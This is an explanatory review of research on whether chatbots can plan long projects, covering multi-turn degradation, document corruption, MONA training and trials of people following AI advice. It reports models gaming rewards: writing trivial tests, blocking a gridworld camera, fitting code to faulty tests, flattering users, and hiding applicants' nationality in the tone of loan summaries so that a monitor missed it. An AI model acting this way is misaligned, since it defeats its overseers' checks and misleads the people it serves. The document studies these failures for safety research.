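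Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, all 15 models did worse when the information they needed arrived in pieces over several turns, with an average loss of 39%. When all the pieces were listed in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the pieces contained nearly everything the models needed, and most of the loss came from receiving them gradually. Spreading the pieces over two turns was enough to cause the loss. The best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, so a user could no longer rely on getting a good one. Minimizing the randomness in the models' word choice hardly helped.

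Laban and colleagues attribute the losses to models answering too early. A model that receives half of the requirements tends to produce a complete solution, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then builds on that solution when the missing facts arrive. It confuses its own text with what the user asked for. The problem does not arise when a task divides into independent parts. When models translated a document two sentences at a time, quality stayed the same. By this reasoning, Ines could safely write a series of unrelated letters in one conversation, but she would risk errors in a budget where each new fact changes the total.

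Restating the facts helped much more in a new conversation than at the end of the old one. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instruction and 59.1 when the simulated user gave the facts one at a time. The score rose to 76.6 when the user repeated every fact in a last message, and to 90.9 when GPT-4o received the same list without the earlier conversation. Leaving the earlier attempts in the input therefore lowered the score by about 14 points. Repeating all the earlier facts in every message, which is more realistic, raised the score only to 65.3.

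Laban and colleagues therefore advise a user whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything the user has said so far, and to take the result to a new conversation. The advice is plausible, but the experimenters got the high score with complete lists they had prepared. A summary from a confused conversation could present the model's assumptions as requirements, and a user who doesn't notice would carry them into every later session.

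Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models have the ability, and that the breakdown comes from a gap between what users mean and what the models take them to mean. They report that a method based on this view considerably reduced the loss across a range of models. If they are right, a user who states her purpose clearly could prevent much of the damage without starting a new session. Under either explanation, the person's job is to make sure the input contains what she wants in a form the model can use.

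The users in the 2025 experiments were simulated and cooperative. They never changed their minds, and by the end they had always supplied everything the task required. Laban and colleagues therefore expect real conversations to go worse. The strongest models they tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Newer models may do better, because the problem became well known and their makers have had time to work on it.

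### Who rewrites the record

If a new session works best with a complete and clean description, somebody has to keep that description correct. The easiest way is to let the model update it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested a similar practice with 19 models, including several of that spring's leading models. They collected real documents from 52 fields, from Python programs and accounting to crystallography and musical notation, and wrote pairs of editing instructions in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model has to split a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them back into one ledger in date order. If the model does both correctly, the result matches the original document.

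This lets the researchers score long chains of edits without writing reference answers. They compare the returned document with the original in a way suited to the field. For a recipe, 0.2 kg of butter counts the same as 200 g, but 800 g counts as serious damage. They ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, with each edit in a separate session. The input also included related but irrelevant files, as it often would in an office. The set-up resembles a user carrying a document from one stateless session to the next without ever reading it.

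| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |

On average, the 19 models lost about half the content. The damage came from a few severe errors scattered through the document, so it is hard to see in a quick read. Performance after two edits poorly predicted performance after twenty, as with GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Results varied greatly by field. Seventeen of the models handled Python almost without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' standard of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

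The losses grew more slowly than they would at a constant rate, so the simple formula overstates the damage here. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept losing content at the rate of its first round trip, 72% of the content would have remained instead of 81%. Its score did not fall in the last two edits. The losses may have slowed because the fragile parts of a document break early and the robust parts remain. The decline is still large for a chain of only 20 edits.

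Four of the models also did the task with software that let them read and write files and run code. On average they lost about six points more with it than without it, and GPT-5.4 lost about three more. The software was basic, and a short program is of little use for the many edits that required judgment about the text. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, written after the paper had attracted attention, calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that it did not measure whether users completed their work or were satisfied. The notes add that commercial systems can reduce the errors with verification steps and tools built for a particular field.

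Fresh sessions don't remove errors that are already in the document. Every session in the editing study was fresh, with no transcript of old mistakes, but errors still accumulated. MAKER also passed a description from call to call, a million times, and the description stayed correct. It was short, each call had a single correct output, and the program compared several outputs before accepting one. The editing study used a long document, with no voting and nobody checking the work.

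If Ines keeps her notes herself and lets the model read but not rewrite them, it can't lose her rent limit from them. If she instead asks it for an updated version of the whole document every Monday, it could drop the limit in any of 26 rewrites over half a year. Neither study included a person, so how much keeping the notes herself would help is a guess, and people also damage notes, as Ines did with her cut in May.

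Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018) describes an older experiment with people on both sides of the handoff. Ought, a research organisation, wanted to know whether many small contributions could replace one long effort of thought. In its relay programming project, people took short turns working on a mathematical programming puzzle, each with only the notes and code of those before them. A suitable puzzle is one that a good programmer would make almost no progress on in ten minutes but would probably solve in five hours, such as finding the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes, counting itself. Each participant is in the position of a stateless model, except that a person can certainly plan.

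One person who had played in and watched such relays described them in the comments on the LessWrong post *Solving math problems by relay*. At first players jumped in, pushed the problem as far as they could and left haphazard notes, but over time they developed shared shorthand and strategies. A clear next step helped the person taking over more than ten pages to read. Deciding beforehand what each part of the work should produce also made that part easier to do. This is one person's impression, and the same person thought the relays allowed few conclusions on the larger scientific question, but it fits the other experiments. Writing a good handoff note means choosing what to include, which requires some idea of the next step, so whoever writes one has already done a little planning. Trials with people show more directly how well ordinary users pass on what a model needs.

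### Plans that a model might keep to itself

In all of these experiments, the plan was written in text that somebody could have read. Whether a model could follow a plan that its user never sees also matters for the direction claim. Two groups have studied this using games in which one player keeps a secret.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and not reveal it. In separate trials they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2 and so on, asking each question 200 times. A player who has a number in mind says yes to exactly one of the ten questions, so over many trials the shares of yes answers must add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models they added up to less than 0.05, because these models almost always said no, whichever number they were asked about. A few others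 came close to 1, but this was weak evidence that they had a number in mind, because the total could change greatly with the range of numbers. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

In another game, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It answered all 250 without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games, and in the others it contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model has no object in mind and tries at each turn to find an answer that fits the earlier ones, which becomes harder as the answers accumulate. When they told the model at every step what the object was, and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, it finished 27.5% of games. That is about twice as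 many, which supports their conclusion, but most games still ended in a contradiction, so writing the state down does not ensure that a model will use it correctly. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a reasoning model might do much better with the same help.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that better models do not remove the difficulty. To follow the proof, suppose a model hosts a game of hangman and the board shows C, A, R and a blank. Both "card" and "cart" fit everything that has happened so far. The player guesses T. The host must fill in the letter if the secret word is "cart" and refuse if it is "card". But a model that receives only the public conversation gets the same input in both cases, so the probability of each reply is also the same, and the model cannot always answer correctly for both words. It can avoid this only by writing the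 word into the conversation, where it is no longer secret, or by storing it somewhere else.

The researchers stopped a game partway and made copies of it. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was another word that also fitted. Ordinary chat models of all sizes gave inconsistent answers. So did models connected to several memory systems that retrieve facts from earlier conversation, because the secret had never been part of that conversation. The same happened when the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness for a medical student to diagnose. The model answered consistently when it had private notes that it updated every turn and that the program put back into its input. Reasoning models write text that the user may not see and that can contain a secret or a plan, but according to Baldelli and colleagues the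 standard chat interfaces discard it before the next turn.

The proof has a gap that matters for long projects. It rules out only models that might have chosen any of several secrets. A model that arrives at the same word every time could play well without storing anything, because it would find the word again at each turn. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o comes close to this. With very little randomness in its choice of words, it said yes to seven in about 90% of trials and almost never to any other number except six. Its yes rates summed to 0.985, close to the 1 expected of a player with a number in mind, because it usually arrived at the same number.

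A stable tendency can therefore have the same effect as a hidden plan, as the argument about advisers and followers requires. A stateless model can follow a long course of action either because the plan is written in the text it is given each session, or because it works the plan out again each time from the description. Ines can find a written plan by reading her notes, though she may not recognise what it will lead to. A plan that the model works out again each time does not appear in the notes, so she would discover it only by comparing the advice of a second model, or by looking back after half a year and noticing that every plan had included a loan. A model with private notes between sessions could also hold on to one particular choice among many.

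### What has to be in the model

If a person breaks the goal into steps, as the experimenters did for the running totals and the puzzle, the model can contribute to a task far longer than it could manage alone. Because the person made the plan, these results support the claim that a person can extend the model's reach, but leave open whether the model can direct the work. To direct it, the model must choose steps that shape what comes later, which requires at least the ability to pick a sensible next step from a description. A person who made that choice at every step would be doing the project herself.

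The table below sorts the parts of planning by whether a person can take them over. Only the evidence on relays comes from experiments with a real person in the loop.

| Competence | Can a person supply it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking down the goal | Yes, with enough knowledge of the field. The person then sets the direction. | Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and a small model made over a million correct moves. In the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues, models given the plan still made execution errors. |
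| Choosing the next step from a description | Only by taking over the project. A person can choose among proposals. | In the conversation experiments of Laban and colleagues, models kept about 95% of their performance when one message contained every requirement. Whether they choose well over months is untested there. |
| Tracking the state | Yes. Most of it is clerical, but it takes care. | In the editing study by Laban and colleagues, leading models lost about a quarter of a document over 20 unchecked edits. Models could not keep an unwritten secret in the tests of Baldelli and colleagues. |
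| Noticing a failing plan | Partly. The person sees results that the model does not, but may not know what early failure looks like. | No direct test. Laban and colleagues found that models build on their own early wrong answers, which makes an outside check valuable. |
| Knowing what to record | Partly. It requires an idea of what later steps will need. | One participant's impressions in *Solving math problems by relay*, and the high scores for complete lists that experimenters had prepared. |

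## Training experiments: a short-sighted model with a far-sighted overseer

Choosing a sensible next step is the part of planning that Ines can't take over without running the whole project herself, so the model must have learned it in training. It gets some of this ability by imitating text written by people who think ahead. More can come from reinforcement learning, which scores the model's actions and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers can choose how far into the future an action's consequences count toward its score. They can therefore train a short-sighted model, leave the foresight to an overseer, and test how well the two work together.

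### How training rewards a model for later consequences

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it. Let r₀ be the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on up to the last step T. Training pushes the model towards the action with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + … + γ^T × r_T

where γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action that earns little now can still score well if it sets up large rewards later.

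This also gives a model an incentive to influence the people who supply the rewards. Suppose a developer trains a business chatbot on the ratings that users give after each session. If the chatbot explains bookkeeping to a user, she rates the reply 0.8 and comes back twice, giving 0.8 each time. If it does the sums without explaining them, she rates the reply 0.7 and comes back five times, giving 0.7 each time. With γ = 1 the totals are 2.4 and 4.2, so training favours the reply that keeps her dependent, although she rated it lower.

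Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed removing the later rewards. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It pushes the model towards the action with the highest value of

r₀ + A₀

where A₀ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the bookkeeping example, 0.8 now beats 0.7, and an overseer who expects the explanation to serve the user well adds to its lead. The overseer can be a person, another model or a whole research team. The approval may depend on how good the step looks, but not on what actually happened afterwards. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, call this foresight through reward, in contrast to the foresight through optimisation that ordinary training produces.

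MONA targets reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It addresses only hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent still has an incentive to make its current step look good to the overseer. The method therefore does nothing to stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear, which takes only one reply.

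### Three tests of the method

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three artificial settings. Both used the same feedback and differed only in whether rewards from later steps counted towards earlier ones.

In the programming setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, first wrote ten tests for a simple problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy graded the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code was scored on the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had led the model to repeat one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA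 wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the models trained with MONA scored lower on average on their own tests but higher on tests the experimenters had kept back.

Trivial tests can be correct, so it isn't obvious why short-sighted training avoided them. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, about this. Lindner thought the grader had probably favoured thorough tests a little, despite its instructions, and said the team had not run a version that rewarded only correctness. So MONA's success here seems to have depended on the overseer having a rough sense of what a good test looks like.

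The loan setting is the most similar to the handoff notes in earlier sections. The model read an invented loan application and wrote a summary, and a monitoring model penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. A second model call then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone, earning +1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one. In the invented data, nationality matched the right answer every time and cash flow matched it 70% of the time. Without knowing the nationality, the second call can average a reward of at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

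The model given ordinary training reached a nearly perfect score, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It conveyed each applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it wrote of a very low debt-to-income ratio, but for an English applicant with the same figures, it included a warning about an extremely low margin. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. A stateless model can learn to pass information to its next call in a note that a monitor has read and approved. In this experiment, it learned to do so because the second call's reward counted towards the first.

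The last setting is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent, a simple program rather than a language model, earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for every move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the intended result is one box. An agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can push both in. The approval for each move was calculated from how well a player who behaved as intended would do after it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took the final rates from data that the original team had released. After ordinary training, agents blocked the camera 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, compared with 0% and 99.9% under MONA.

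Because the board is so simple, Farquhar and colleagues could also vary how many moves ahead the agent was trained to look. Agents trained to look further ahead blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, but over a range of horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

MONA earns less training reward than ordinary training almost by definition. In the loan setting, it scores 0.4, while ordinary training gets a nearly perfect score. All of that extra reward came from behaviour the experimenters didn't want, so these settings can't show how much performance MONA loses when an unexpected strategy is also a good one. Long-range training also doesn't always produce long-range strategies. In a fourth setting, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues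 expected ordinary training to lead to agreements across auctions. The agents tried some but never settled on one.

### The overseer's foresight sets the limit

Under MONA, the model and overseer can together follow a long course of action only if the overseer can see at each step that it leads somewhere good. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal case in which the overseer rates every step by how well the task would go if a particular expert finished it from there. Perfect short-sighted training then produces a policy at least as good as the expert's, and if the expert is perfect, the policy is too. The model only has to choose the next step well, because the ratings use the expert's judgement to account for the later ones.

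The overseer only has to recognise the plan, not invent it. Lindner told Filan that he finds it much easier to judge research proposals than to come up with them, which is why he expects such a model to exceed its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give move 37 as an example of what the model would probably miss. The Go program AlphaGo played it in a 2016 game it won against the champion Lee Sedol, and experts at first took it for a mistake. Filan thinks the example is weaker than it looks, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested measuring this limit by training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and seeing how much better than the amateur it becomes.

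When a developer trains a chatbot this way, the overseer is the developer or somebody it employs, not Ines. MONA then has the same limit as Drexler's proposal for advisers. It removes one reason to influence Ines, but the overseer's own opinions still shape the model, so an overseer who thinks borrowing usually pays off will still produce a model that favours loans.

How the overseer arrives at its approval affects whether the model learns to hack its reward. In a variation on the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the original model make the final decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. Reward hacking came back, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed copy. They warn of the same problem when a human overseer finishes the task, since the model can earn approval by nudging the person into completing a plan without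 realising it. Ines is in the same position as the fixed copy, so a developer that rewards advice according to what users achieve with it gives the model an incentive to influence what they do.

Approval that doesn't depend on outcomes at all has to come from a prediction, and good predictions are hard to produce automatically. Heath tested this on the board with the boxes by replacing the exact calculation with two small classifiers, one estimating the chance of the intended behaviour and the other the chance of blocking the camera. In the best run the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the job only 11.9% of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of camera-blocking is weak evidence of safety. His runs lasted 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most results come from a single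 run. Heath is an independent researcher, his preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and he used AI tools to produce parts of the code and some of the runs. The preprint confirms the original contrast from the released data but does not repeat the full training.

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that approval can fail even when it involves no real outcomes, because the overseer can be fooled by the future he imagines. In his example, which Filan retold, an overseer reads the first paragraph of a book that an AI system is writing. He imagines a finished book that sells well, doesn't notice that it would be propaganda for AI, and approves. Lindner accepted that this could happen but thought training was unlikely to find such plans. He and Filan worked out that the overseer is at risk when he foresees the good result but not how it comes about. If he foresees neither, he has no reason to approve, and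 if he foresees both, he objects. Filan added that foreseeing only the result is especially likely when a step hands work to a company or another person, since the overseer can check what they are supposed to achieve but not how they will do it. Most of what a chatbot proposes to Ines hands work to other people in this way.

Farquhar and colleagues offer no guarantees. A model might reason during a session about what it is and take a single step that commits later sessions to a course of action. Training gives it no incentive to do this, but doesn't rule it out. One reader of the blog post compared the sessions to generations in an economic model, each pursuing its own interest and sometimes limiting what the next can do. The researchers did not recommend the method for early 2025 systems, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still notice and correct. *Reward Hacking in the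 Era of Large Models*, a survey published in 2026, describes agents that go through required procedures without using the results, and it lists MONA among the methods for countering multi-step deception.

### Long-run effects without long-range training

Five years before MONA, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that it can be hard to keep a learner short-sighted. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour, such as when a news service drives away the readers whose clicks it can't predict. Krueger et al. call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and they looked for changes in training that would make the learner act on it.

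In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It loses half a point every round, loses another half point if it cooperates, and gains a point if it cooperated in the round before. An agent that always cooperates therefore scores 0 per round and one that always defects scores −0.5, but within any single round, defecting scores half a point more than cooperating. With γ = 0, the learner should consider only the current round and defect, and ordinary short-sighted learners did.

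Krueger and colleagues then trained groups of these learners and at regular intervals replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. Large groups often learned to cooperate. Each learner still adjusted only to its current reward, but the copying favoured those that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Agents trained with Q-learning, another short-sighted method, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs without any copying. Q-learning estimates the value of each move from experience, and since the agent mostly repeats its last move, it mainly compares cooperating after cooperating with defecting after defecting.

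The same effect appeared in a simulated news service, where showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic and affected whether they came back. Some change in the readers was therefore inevitable, but with copying, their interests and the mix of readers changed faster. The service also predicted clicks better. Among learners that predicted at least 60% of clicks correctly, copying caused more change in the readers at the same level of accuracy.

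They tried to fix this by rotating the learners through parallel environments, so that none stayed to benefit from its own influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service. Sending Ines to a different copy of the same chatbot every Monday would not help either, because the copies share weights and tendencies.

These experiments used small learners in invented worlds and predate today's chatbots. Later researchers found related behaviour in language models. Farquhar and colleagues cite, among others, a 2024 study by Williams and colleagues of manipulation and deception in models optimised for user feedback.

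Although all of these effects require training, other work showed that long-run effects can also build up afterward, through feedback loops between a model's outputs and the world. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on training models to write code over several turns, traces the idea of in-context reward hacking to 2024 papers by Pan and colleagues and by McKee-Reid and colleagues. In such a loop, the model's weights stay fixed. The model proposes something, receives feedback as text, and proposes an improved version, gradually exploiting whatever the feedback fails to measure.

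Ines could set up a loop like this with a chatbot that keeps nothing between sessions. Suppose she asks every Monday for a better advertisement and pastes in the earlier ones with the number of clicks each received. The advertisements that exaggerate her discounts get more clicks, so the next one exaggerates a little more. By the summer she is making claims she can't honour. In each session the model considers only the next advertisement, and it is never trained on the clicks. The exaggeration builds up because her document carries the results from one session to the next, and the customers' clicks determine which advertisements the model imitates.

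Newer models still show this kind of reward hacking. *COBALT* gave models feedback from tests that contained errors and found that even the latest models often adapted their code to the faulty tests. Adding such feedback to the training data reduced the problem without removing it. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that when models optimise code repeatedly against a public score, the gap between that score and a private one widens with the number of steps. Letting the model look back over its own work helped only in some conditions. Both results concern code, where a hidden test can reveal the gap. Ines has no such test for her advertisements, so she would have to notice the exaggeration herself.

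### What a developer would have to hold fixed

A developer that wants its model to stay short-sighted while people act on the outputs has to keep the reward for each reply free of everything that happens later, including the user's later ratings, how her project turns out and whether she comes back. It also has to ignore later events when choosing between finished versions. If it releases whichever version keeps more users after a month, it selects for later effects, as the copying did in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues, even if the training of each version was perfectly short-sighted. Retraining on conversations with people whom earlier versions influenced could bring the same information back in through the data.

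Each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. In a chat the natural step is one reply, but a reply can contain a plan for six months, and the method offers no protection within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step too small to do unacceptable harm on its own. The harm a chatbot's reply can do depends on how the user acts on it, so the developer would have to judge a business plan by its likely consequences, even if the text is short.

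The overseer also has to remain independent of the model's advice. After half a year of following the model's plans, Ines can no longer judge them independently, and usage records suggest that people sometimes approve of replies that take decisions away from them. Both findings weaken the assumption in the tool-AI debate that a user who approves each step keeps control. A developer would need overseers who have not been following the advice and who can notice when a good result would be reached by bad means.

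Training can't control what users paste back into the model. Even if every reward was short-sighted, a user who returns with a record of earlier results can create the kind of loop that produced the exaggerated advertisements. Before release, a developer could run the finished model through a long series of simulated sessions, once with earlier results in the input and once without. If the proposals drift only when the results are included, the feedback loop is causing the drift, and further changes to the reward would probably not remove it.

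## Trials with people who carry out a model's advice

A chatbot's plan for a bicycle shop has no effect unless Ines carries it out, however the developer trained the chatbot. She has to follow the advice correctly, describe the results, keep coming back, and remember her own reasons well enough to notice when the plan no longer fits them. In the experiments on models, programs or simulated users did most of this work. Trials with real people give some idea of how well people do it, although many of the researchers were interested in something else.

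### Eight weeks with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that comes close to Ines's situation, because novices worked on a practical project for weeks and the researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, and gave the other 77 access to any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI as well. The trial ran from June to August 2025, so these were models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks.

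Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40% with the models and 19% without. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

The team then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. But partial progress also suggests a benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of people with models than without reached the step,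 and on one task people with models succeeded about six days earlier.

The four people who finished with a model's help did physical work that no chatbot could have done alone, so in a trivial sense they extended what the model could do. But people without a model finished about as often, so there is little reason to credit the models for the completed sequences. The models seem to have helped people get started and get further, as one would expect from systems that are good at proposing a next step.

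### Where the advice gets lost

Some of the advice was wrong, and the novices often couldn't tell. In the transcripts, participants had no trouble getting step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but the models frequently gave incorrect answers in a task that required choosing the right materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct ones about equally often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or to think of the follow-up question that would expose it. In the earlier calculation of handoff losses, such a person has a low repair rate, so more of the model's errors carry over into the next session.

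The models may also have lacked information they needed. Novices can struggle to describe what a photograph would show at once, yet 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. But on the one task where enough people succeeded to check, neither heavier use nor more images was associated with a better chance of success, so typing more evidently did not ensure that a model got the information it needed. Some of the skill may also be hard to convey in text, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

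Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. This is evidence against the idea that long use alone makes people follow a model uncritically. But the participants could submit their work for assessment and quickly find out if it had failed, whereas Ines won't learn for a year or more whether the loan was a mistake.

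Experts also rely on a model's wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a trial with 46 licensed physicians whose work includes assessing skin conditions. Each completed 16 pairs of decisions, and the invitation did not mention that the model's answers and citations were wrong on some of the questions. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have. The researchers drew the questions from a pool on which the model was right about 86% of the time. People have good reason to check an adviser less when it is usually right, but they are then more likely to miss its remaining errors.

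### Liking advice and acting on it

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to decide on a donation after talking with an AI chatbot, after talking with another person, or without advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. Yet donations did not differ between the groups. The study tested one conversation about one donation, which is very different from half a year of weekly advice, but its result is a reason not to treat trust in a chatbot as evidence that it influences what people do.

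The results are more encouraging when researchers ask people whether they followed the advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Some of them may have done the same thing without the advice. The paper also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. If this carries over to business, Ines would be more likely to reject a poorly argued step than a well-argued one that leads away from her aims.

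People also use advice from chatbots in decisions outside the laboratory. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026) describes a four-week diary study by Cao and colleagues in which Chinese patients used language models for information, emotional support and other purposes while seeking care. Usage records also include people who follow a chatbot's scripts word for word.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a trial in which 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationship advice on each of five days. Participants found the chatbot more competent and useful over the five days, and they reported following its advice a little more. In two of the three groups, they also felt less comfortable afterwards about asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether these changes came from the chatbot or from spending a week answering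 questions about relationships. If the chatbot does make people less comfortable asking others for advice, that matters for Ines, because a friend who runs a shop is one of the few people likely to ask why the repair business now needs a loan.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial that comes closer to testing the direction claim, because it compared chatbots with different tendencies. Researchers randomly assigned 1,400 adults in the United States to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 sessions over three weeks about personal situations in which they were considering, or had already taken, a questionable action. The flattering chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. A constant tendency in a model can therefore have effects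 that outlast a session, at least on how users feel. This result does not establish whether participants also made different choices, and the researchers recorded the actions people took on the advice only as a secondary measure.

### How often people come back

Paid trial participants reliably return to a chatbot. In the laboratory trial, 128 of 153 people attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 999 of the 1,107 people who started finished. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 60 adults to talk to a chatbot about stress every two days for four weeks, and recorded 772 of 780 possible sessions.

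People have less reason to return to an AI system once nobody is paying them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which one group talked to a companion chatbot every day for 21 days while another played word games. In a later survey answered by 65 people from each group, 14 had continued with the chatbot and 40 with the word games. The chatbot offered company, not help with a project, so its users had no unfinished work to bring them back.

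Averages can also hide how unevenly people return. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of a wellbeing app that participants used on an average of 3.49 days a week, although the researchers required only two. The standard deviation, which measures how far individuals differ from the average, was 3.46 days, almost the largest possible for a number between 0 and 7. If that figure is right, roughly half the participants opened the app nearly every day and the other half hardly ever opened it. A model's influence over several months would then be concentrated in a minority of users, and calculating it for an average user would make little sense.

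### Remembering the work and its origin

A person who returns to earlier work must also remember it. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, measured how well people knew texts they had just written with a chatbot. In the four-month study, 54 students in the Boston area, split into three groups of 18, wrote short essays over three sessions using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Eighteen of the 54 came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

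The Decoder reports in *ChatGPT might be draining your brain, MIT warns* that, after the first session, more than 80% of the ChatGPT users struggled to quote from the essay they had just finished, and none quoted it perfectly. They also felt the least ownership of their essays. Scalp electrodes recorded weaker connections between brain regions in this group than in the others. The researchers call the downside of such reliance "cognitive debt".

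Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, dispute much of this. They calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 participants, and note that some comparisons rest on two to four essays per group. The preprint is inconsistent about which group quoted better in the fourth session. Students with a search engine quoted as well as students without any tool, which doesn't fit the idea that more help means more cognitive debt. Stanković and colleagues also question whether quoting a sentence is a good measure of learning, since understanding an argument matters more. Kosmyna's team had asked the students about their arguments but did not report the answers.

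Kosmyna has described the study more cautiously than many headlines did. She told *Scientific American* ("Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?") that it cannot show whether habitual use changes how people think in the long term. On the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers ask readers to treat the conclusions as preliminary because the preprint had not been peer-reviewed when they posted it.

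One modest, believable finding from the study applies to Ines. People don't remember the wording of a text that a chatbot largely wrote for them, even a few minutes later. When Ines lets the model write her handoff note and pastes it into the next session, she may not notice a missing sentence because she never committed it to memory.

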